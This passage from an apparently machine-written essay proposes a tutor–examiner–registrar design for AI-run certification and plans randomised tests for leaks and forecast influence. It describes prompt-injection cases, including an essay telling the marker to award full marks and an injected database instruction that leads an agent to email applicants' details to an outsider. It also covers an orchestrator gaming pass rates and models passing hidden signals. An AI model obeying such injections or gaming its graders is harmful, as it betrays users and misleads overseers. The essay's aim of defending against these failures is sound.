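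The sealed record shows what Maya could do before the tutor had any influence on her. Because the tutor can't see the record, it also can't teach in a way that makes the forecast come true. This has a small drawback for Maya, since the tutor has to spend part of the first lesson finding out what the entry test already showed.

The registrar must not let the lessons start before the log has confirmed the seal. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to enforce rules about the order of steps. It turns an agent's plan into a diagram of every path the agent could take and checks each path before the agent runs any step. Two of its rule types fit the tutor well: "no teaching until the score is sealed" and "no teaching once the exam is open".

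In a test based on a company's computer-security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that broke such rules, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the comparison shows what the extension adds, not how often it would matter. CaMeLoT also checks one short plan at a time, whereas Maya's course lasts for months, so the registrar would have to check the order against its stored records instead.

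In the fifth week, the tutor looks for typical exam questions to use as practice. It has no tool for opening them, so it writes its own from the published syllabus. In the eighth week, it notes that Maya works hard and deserves to pass. The examiner never sees this note, because the Chinese Wall blocks anyone who has read the exam from opening the teaching records.

At the end of the course, the registrar stops the lessons and opens an exam with new questions. Maya ends one answer with an instruction to the marker to award full marks. A quarantined model reads the answer and can return only a whole number from 0 to 5, so the instruction can't alter her other marks or reach the certificate. The instruction might still turn a 2 into a 5, because hidden instructions can corrupt what the quarantined model returns, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. Another examiner should therefore re-mark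 a random sample of papers.

Maya scores 58, two marks short of a pass. New York's teachers often raised marks like hers. In this system, the tutor can't change the mark, and the examiner can't change it once it is logged. The registrar sends Maya the result and names one syllabus topic for her to study again. She can share this with the tutor before she takes a new exam.

The registrar keeps each result short and releases it once per attempt, because many small releases could together reveal the answer key. The key for 40 questions with four options each holds 80 bits of information, so 80 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to reconstruct it. The other rules would protect very little if the tutor could keep asking the examiner whether an answer was right.

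The table matches each failure with the rule that should stop it and the evidence for that rule in agents.

| Failure | Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor reads the exam questions | Least privilege | FIDES and CaMeL enforce limits on tool use in office tasks |
| The tutor's opinion influences the mark | Chinese Wall | A mathematical model, with no test on a tutor |
| An essay takes control of the examiner's tools | Labels and a quarantined marker | No successful attacks on FIDES, and almost none on CaMeL |
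| An essay earns a mark it doesn't deserve | Repeat marking of a sample | Labels don't prevent this |
| Teaching starts before the score is sealed | A rule about order | CaMeLoT enforced similar rules on short plans |
| Someone alters the entry score later | Fingerprint in an outside log | Proposed here for the tutor |
| Results gradually reveal the questions | One short result per attempt | FIDES can restrict answers, but its main tests left this feature out |

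### An orchestrator with both goals

Many agent systems have an orchestrator, a model that divides a job among other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can fail even when CaMeL protects every agent. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a command and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

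Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending commands and data between agents through separate channels. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Separating the channels lowered the agents' success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

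However, these defences assume that the planner is honest and that the danger comes from outside data. If a tutoring company rewarded its orchestrator for both good teaching and a high pass rate, the orchestrator could ask the examiner for an easier paper or tell the tutor which topics to drill. No hostile text would be involved, and every command would come from the agent that the system trusts most. The registrar in the proposed design is therefore a fixed program with no reward, and nobody should later replace it with a more flexible model.

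Labels also don't prevent some indirect leaks. FIDES stops an agent from copying restricted data into the wrong place, but an observer could still infer something about that data from the agent's choices. If the registrar scheduled extra lessons on fractions only when the exam covered fractions, the timetable would reveal the topic. Cooperating models might also pass each other hidden information that none of these rules detects.

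### Training and staff

The labels protect data while the agents run, but the company will also train new versions of the tutor. If it uses certificate results as the reward, the tutor can adapt to the exam without reading any of the questions, for example by learning that the examiner gives long answers higher scores. FIDES's logic implies that a model trained on exam results should inherit their label and lose permission to teach. But FIDES labels only messages and variables, and not a model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

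Scores on an outside exam can still serve as the reward if the company certifies learners with a different exam. The company should keep certificate results out of the training data, and the outside log should record every time someone reads them in bulk.

Employees can undo the separation too. An analyst with access to both stores might match lesson transcripts with marks on individual questions, then give the teaching team a list of phrases that score well. No one would have read a file without permission. Under Brewer and Nash's policy, reading one store would close the other to that analyst. Their paper notes that this makes it harder to cover for a sick employee, because a manager must first check what the replacement has already read, so the company must keep a complete history of access.

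Sanitised reports can give the teaching team some of what it needs. An average mark for each topic across 1,000 learners reveals little about any one of them, but an average across three may reveal a lot. A small company might not have enough people for separate teaching and exam teams, in which case it would do better to buy the exam from someone else. If an employee with administrator access opens both stores, the outside log can't prevent the breach, but it makes it easier to discover as long as the employee can't switch the logging off.

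### Are two copies of one model independent?

The cheapest way to build the examiner is to run a second copy of the tutor's model with different instructions. The copies would have separate memories and tools but the same weights. The computer security principle of least common mechanism is relevant here. *Security Design Principles* (2012) explains that mechanisms shared by several users may open unintended paths between them. Shared weights don't pass information about Maya from the tutor to the examiner, but they do give both agents the same preferences and factual errors.

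*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own output over that of other models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%, and removing the marking guide didn't weaken it. The researchers suggest that models respond to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they prefer, which would explain why hiding the author's name does so little.

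Some earlier studies probably exaggerated the effect. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model often judges badly on questions it can't answer itself, whoever wrote the answers. When they allowed for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. Those examples accounted for almost 90% of the total self-preference measured in the earlier work, so the bias remains but is less widespread than it seemed. Choosing a different model from the same company as the judge may not remove it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges also favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them.

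These experiments tested answers written by models, whereas Maya writes her own. But after twelve weeks with the tutor, she may explain things in the same order and with the same phrases as it does, so an examiner with the same weights as the tutor might grade her answers unusually highly. This is a plausible extension of the evidence, and a trial could test it by comparing how the examiner and human markers grade learners taught by different tutors.

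Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, particularly when they come from the same developer or share a basic design. The overlap was also higher among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that it makes models less useful for checking one another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

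Such correlations could affect how reliable the certificate is. If the tutor and the examiner are each wrong about 5% of topics, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that the examiner is wrong about a topic that the tutor has taught wrongly is 0.05 + 0.95*r*.

| Examiner | Correlation | Mistakes the examiner shares, out of every 10 the tutor teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the tutor's | 0 | 0.5 |
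| As similar as two people | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| As similar as models from different companies | 0.77 | 7.8 |
| An exact copy that always answers alike | 1 | 10 |

The 0.77 figure comes from forecasts of events. A surprising event makes any two forecasters wrong together, so models may make the same mistakes less often in algebra. An examiner model bought from another company might still catch only a minority of the tutor's errors.

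Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. A panel of examiners could therefore outvote the only one that spotted the tutor's mistake.

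A second copy of the tutor's model can't independently check whether the tutor taught the right thing. Subject experts could write the answer key without using the model, and ordinary code could compare it with Maya's answers wherever a question has one correct result. If the tutor had taught her a wrong formula, she would lose the marks, and the company could find out why. Essays still need a judge, so people should mark at least a sample of them.

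## Testing whether the separation works

Even after the tutor and the examiner have worked separately for a year, a close match between the forecasts and the learners' results proves little if anyone has acted on the forecasts. Good extra lessons can make a correct warning look wrong, and work that is too easy can make a mistaken warning look right. A fair test needs either results that the forecasts haven't influenced or a comparison that shows how much the forecasts changed them.

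### Four layers of contaminated evidence

A criterion is contaminated when the score it is meant to check has influenced it. *Mental AI* (Kim, 2026) calls this "post-deployment criterion endogeneity" and examines it in systems that infer something about a person's mind and act on the inference. Such a system can change a person's condition, how they understand themselves, how they express themselves, and how institutions treat them. The table applies these four layers to a tutor that rates a learner as lacking confidence in maths.

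| Layer | What might change after the rating | Evidence that then seems to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Easier exercises leave the learner less practised and less sure of the material | Exam marks |
| Self-understanding | The learner hears the label and adopts it | A questionnaire about confidence |
| Expression | The learner writes hesitant answers because they bring more hints | Lesson transcripts |
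| Institutional treatment | The school moves the learner to a lower class | School records |

Evidence about people's abilities can change even when the abilities don't. Kim cites an experiment in which job applicants who expected a computer to evaluate their interviews gave shorter answers, and did less to create a false impression, than those who expected a human. The two groups presumably had the same abilities.

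Some criteria are easier to contaminate than others. Kim calls a criterion "external" if its meaning doesn't depend on whether the person accepts the system's label, as with loan repayment or body temperature. A "reflexive" criterion, such as self-reported anxiety, comes partly from how people interpret themselves. An exam result is mostly external, so the tutor can change it only by changing what learners know or how they answer. A learner's rating of their own skill is reflexive, and it can fall as their skill rises because a good course teaches people to judge themselves more strictly.

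Kim's conceptual paper reports no new data but offers ten propositions for others to test. In one, Kim predicts that a system's scores will agree better with later evidence from people exposed to its responses than with evidence collected independently. Kim accepts that the theory would apply far less widely if this difference did not appear.

### From sealed scores to random rechecks

These tests are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The simplest is to generate a score and hide it from everyone until the outcome is known. The design with a separate examiner and registrar already does this with each learner's entry forecast. This test measures how well the system judges people, but not what happens once someone uses its judgements.

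A school can measure the effect of disclosure by showing some learners their scores without changing their teaching. Suppose it randomly divides learners with a forecast of 40% into three groups (the results are invented).

| What happens to the forecast | Learners who pass |
|---|---|
| Nobody sees it until after the exam | 40% |
| The learner sees it, but the teaching stays the same | 34% |
| The learner sees it and gets extra lessons | 55% |

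The forecast was correct. Seeing it lowered learners' scores by 6 points, and the lessons raised them by 21. A school with results from only the last group would have concluded that the forecast was 15 points too low.

Teachers complicate this comparison because their response may depend on how many forecasts they see. Raji and Liu describe a remedy from economics, which is to randomise at two levels. A study could randomly assign some schools to show forecasts for all their learners and others to show them for only a quarter, with that quarter also chosen at random.

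Blinded assessors, who judge a person without knowing the score, keep the criterion independent of it. In *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, Kim points out that a clinician who has seen the system's classification can no longer give an independent opinion. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

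A second AI model is a weak substitute for a blinded person. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence in medical answers by 24.7 points when one AI model judged them, but by only 13.1 points when a model from another family did. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model. Human assessors disagree too, so several should mark the same work to show whether the gap between the examiner and a human marker is larger than the usual gap between two humans.

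Delaying the measurement helps expose gains that don't last. If the tutor's learners fall from 80 marks to 60 in the six months after the course, while learners taught elsewhere fall from 75 to 68, the tutor probably drilled answers that its learners soon forgot. The comparison group is essential because everyone forgets something. Delay is less useful for detecting lasting influence, since a learner who has adopted a label may still believe it six months later.

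Random backchecks, like those that exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat, catch errors that nobody suspected. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend them for AI judges that grade other medical AI systems. In their example, an AI system writes up a consultation but omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's marking guide has no item for follow-up advice, the note passes. If developers keep whichever version the judge scores highest, the omission may spread. The judge can't refer the case to a clinician because it hasn't detected the problem, so clinicians need to read a random sample of the notes that passed. They should also sample cases where judge and clinician agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

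The rate of agreement in a backcheck does not show what share of the bad cases was caught. Suppose a judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes, misses five unsafe ones and raises five false alarms. It has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there were 50 of them, but none if there were only five. A school that rechecks certificates should likewise report what share of unskilled learners the exam stopped, as well as how often the two markings agreed.

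### Randomly assigned predictions

The most direct way to test whether predictions change outcomes is to assign the predictions at random. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes such a test for predictions with two values, such as "pass" and "fail". Each person has an equal chance of receiving either prediction, regardless of their record, and the researchers then compare the two groups' outcomes.

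Assigning predictions at random makes the two groups alike in everything but the prediction they receive, so a difference in their results must come from the prediction or from chance. Comparing people who received different predictions from a real model would not work, because a good model predicts "fail" for weaker learners, who would do worse even if they never heard the prediction. Random assignment also lets developers run the test before they have trained a model.

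Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the number of people needed in each group. Slightly rearranged, their formula is

N = 3.841 × 2*m*(1 − *m*) / (*a*₁ − *a*₀)²

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the pass rates after the two predictions and *m* is the average of those rates. The number 3.841 is a threshold for the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far apart the groups' results are. If the predictions have no effect, the statistic exceeds this threshold only 5% of the time. For pass rates of 50% and 60%, *m* is 0.55, so N = 3.841 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 190.

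A study of that size would miss the effect about half the time. The formula sets N so that the expected difference just reaches the threshold, and chance will put the observed difference below it about as often as above. Statisticians usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. This requires replacing 3.841 with about 7.85, which roughly doubles the size of each group.

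| Pass rates after the two predictions | People per group by the formula | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 190 | 390 |
| 50% and 55% | 770 | 1,570 |
| 50% and 52% | 4,800 | 9,800 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with the people available "regions of indistinguishability". A school with 500 learners in each group would have 80% power only for differences of about 9 points or more.

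Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset collected to study this kind of influence, so they adapted one from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended clothes at random positions on the page. They treated the position (left or right) as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the men's data, position had a tiny but statistically significant effect, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. In the women's data, where the full dataset showed no effect, the test gave a false positive no more than about 5% of the time.

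The test can also miss a large influence because it compares averages. If a forecast of failure makes half the learners work harder and the other half give up, the pass rate may not change. A significant difference is therefore good evidence of influence, but the lack of one doesn't show that the forecasts are harmless. Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance to examine groups likely to react differently, such as learners retaking the course, though each group must then be large enough to test by itself.

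### When random predictions would do harm

A random prediction does little harm when it decides where a shop displays a shirt. Telling doctors that randomly chosen patients will die would be indefensible, because the doctors might withdraw treatment. Telling randomly chosen learners that they have no chance of passing is also wrong, because some might give up and fail. Random scores are easier to defend when the stakes are low and people have agreed to take part, knowing that some scores will be meaningless.

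A school can instead randomise whether learners see their true forecasts, which involves no false statements. It could also randomise the rounding, so that a learner with a 55% chance hears "about 50%" or "about 60%". In the earlier invented example, each 10 points added to the forecast raised the pass rate by 8 points. If learners responded that strongly to the rounding, the two groups would have pass rates of 50% and 58%, and the school would need about 610 learners in each group to detect the difference with 80% power. With a weaker response, it would need thousands.

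Another option is a hold-out group, whose members receive standard treatment whatever the model predicts. Fybish and Susnjak explain that this group's results can be used to check and retrain the model without bias. But if the model's warnings lead to useful help, the group goes without it, which is why hold-outs are hard to arrange in hospitals.

A cut-off score can sometimes replace random assignment. The Wisconsin dropout study used one to compare similar pupils with and without the high-risk label. According to *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), this kind of comparison is almost as reliable as a randomised trial for people close to the threshold, if treatment depends strictly on crossing it. The ordinary method has problems with models that keep learning, because one patient's treatment can affect the data that later determine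 another patient's score. The paper adapts the method to these models and tests it in simulations based on a model of heart and circulatory disease.

The comparison also fails if someone can move people across the cutoff. Teachers in New York did this by changing exam marks, so pupils just above the pass mark were no longer similar to those just below it.

If no acceptable experiment is large enough to detect influence, developers can look for it in ordinary records, but this usually requires more data and stronger assumptions. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that when random tests are too costly or unethical and no other method works, it may be wrong to deploy the model at all. That rule is sensible for high-stakes certificates but would be too strict for a tutor's private hints, where an undetected effect of one or two points matters much less.

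### Measuring influence in the field

Outside researchers can sometimes measure a system's influence without the company's help. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) did this for search engines, using a browser extension called Powermeter. The extension randomly rearranged participants' Google and Bing results, for example by swapping the first two, and recorded which result they clicked. The European Commission's case against Google inspired the study. In 2017 the Commission fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

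Over five months, 85 people produced about 57,000 clicks. Google's top result normally received 43% of clicks, but only 24% when the extension moved it down one place. That 19-point drop is a lower bound on Google's performative power over clicks on that result, since Google could make larger changes than a swap. Moving the result down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points.

Hardt and colleagues had earlier derived a similar bound from existing research on search advertising. In that research, moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of about 21%.

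The Powermeter team took several steps to avoid influencing participants in other ways. The extension hid each page until it had finished rearranging it, which took about 40 milliseconds, and it kept the same arrangement if someone repeated a search. The researchers ignored each person's first four days, when they might have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. The team also kept the changes small. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation had ended after a week because users noticed the results had become worse.

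In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. Clicks would therefore have seemed to confirm any ranking the search engine chose, much as a tutor's records can seem to confirm its forecasts. Moving results around let the experiment separate the effect of relevance from that of position. Google's usual top result attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there, so its clicks reflected relevance as well as the influence of its position.

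The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. Later experiments have been much larger. Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to test five ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. The control group's posts passed through the same server unchanged, so any delay affected every group. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 45% removed it within a week. Such losses can bias a comparison if one version drives away more people than another, so researchers should report them for each group.

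*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. The platforms differ, but a system's influence may also last after it is switched off, so switching it off may not reveal that influence. A school that tested its tutor only by taking it away from existing learners could miss a lasting influence for the same reason, so it should include learners who have never used the tutor.

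### A test plan for the tutor

The plan proposed below is for the certifying tutor with a separate examiner and assumes 1,600 new learners a year. An outside organisation makes the random draws and keeps the results, because the company profits from a favourable report.

Half the learners see their entry forecast before an outside exam, and the other half see it afterward. With 800 in each group, the comparison has 80% power to detect a difference of about 7 points in the pass rate. A difference would show that forecasts influence learners, so anyone checking the forecasts' accuracy should use only the learners who hadn't seen theirs before the exam. It would not show a leak between the tutor and the examiner.

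Five other comparisons look for leaks.

| Test | Expected if the roles are separate | Result that would show a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before lessons start, draw at random which of two equally important topics each learner's exam will cover | The tutor gives both topics equal time | The tutor spends more time on the topic in the draw |
| After the last lesson, add a favourable comment to the teaching records of a random half | Both halves get the same average mark | The half with the comment gets higher marks |
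| Mix the examiner's questions with new ones from outside experts | The tutor's learners find the new questions harder by no more than other learners do | The tutor's learners do unusually well on the examiner's questions alone |
| Have people re-mark a random fifth of papers without seeing the mark or who taught the learner | The examiner is equally strict with all learners | The examiner is more generous to the tutor's learners |
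| Retest 150 random certificate holders six months later | The share with the skill stays about the same each year | The share falls while the pass rate rises |

The topic draw is the cleanest of these tests because only a leak or chance can connect the draw to the tutor's lessons. Without a leak, the tutor would spend more time on the drawn topic for about half the learners. If a leak raised that share to 54%, a test on 1,600 learners would detect it about nine times in ten.

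The new questions also detect leaks through training, where the tutor has learned the examiner's habits without seeing any particular paper. Suppose the tutor's learners answer 74% of the examiner's questions correctly and 62% of the new ones, while learners taught elsewhere answer 70% and 66%. The tutor's learners drop 12 points on the new questions, 8 more than the other learners, which suggests that the tutor has been tailoring its teaching to the examiner. If the topic draw shows no leak, the likely cause is training rather than a faulty file permission.

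In the opening example, the share of certificate holders who had the skill fell from 92% to 81% when scores rose but skill did not. Retesting about 150 holders before the change and 150 after it gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, if the retest measures the skill reliably.

Five tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The outside organisation should therefore repeat any failed test on new learners before it accuses the company of a leak, and the company should hold back new certificates in the meantime if the first result was large. Clean results rule out only leaks big enough to detect with this many learners.

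Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a sealed set of cases stops being independent once its results guide revisions, so if developers use the new questions to improve the tutor, the experts have to write more. Whenever the company updates the examiner's model, the new version should mark a fixed set of old papers, so that the company doesn't mistake a change in the examiner for a change in the learners.

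Abou Mrad and colleagues also want developers to decide in advance what would make them withdraw a new version, although they present their requirements as proposals that still need testing. The tutor's company could commit to restoring the previous version if learners do worse on the outside experts' questions, even if more of them earn certificates.
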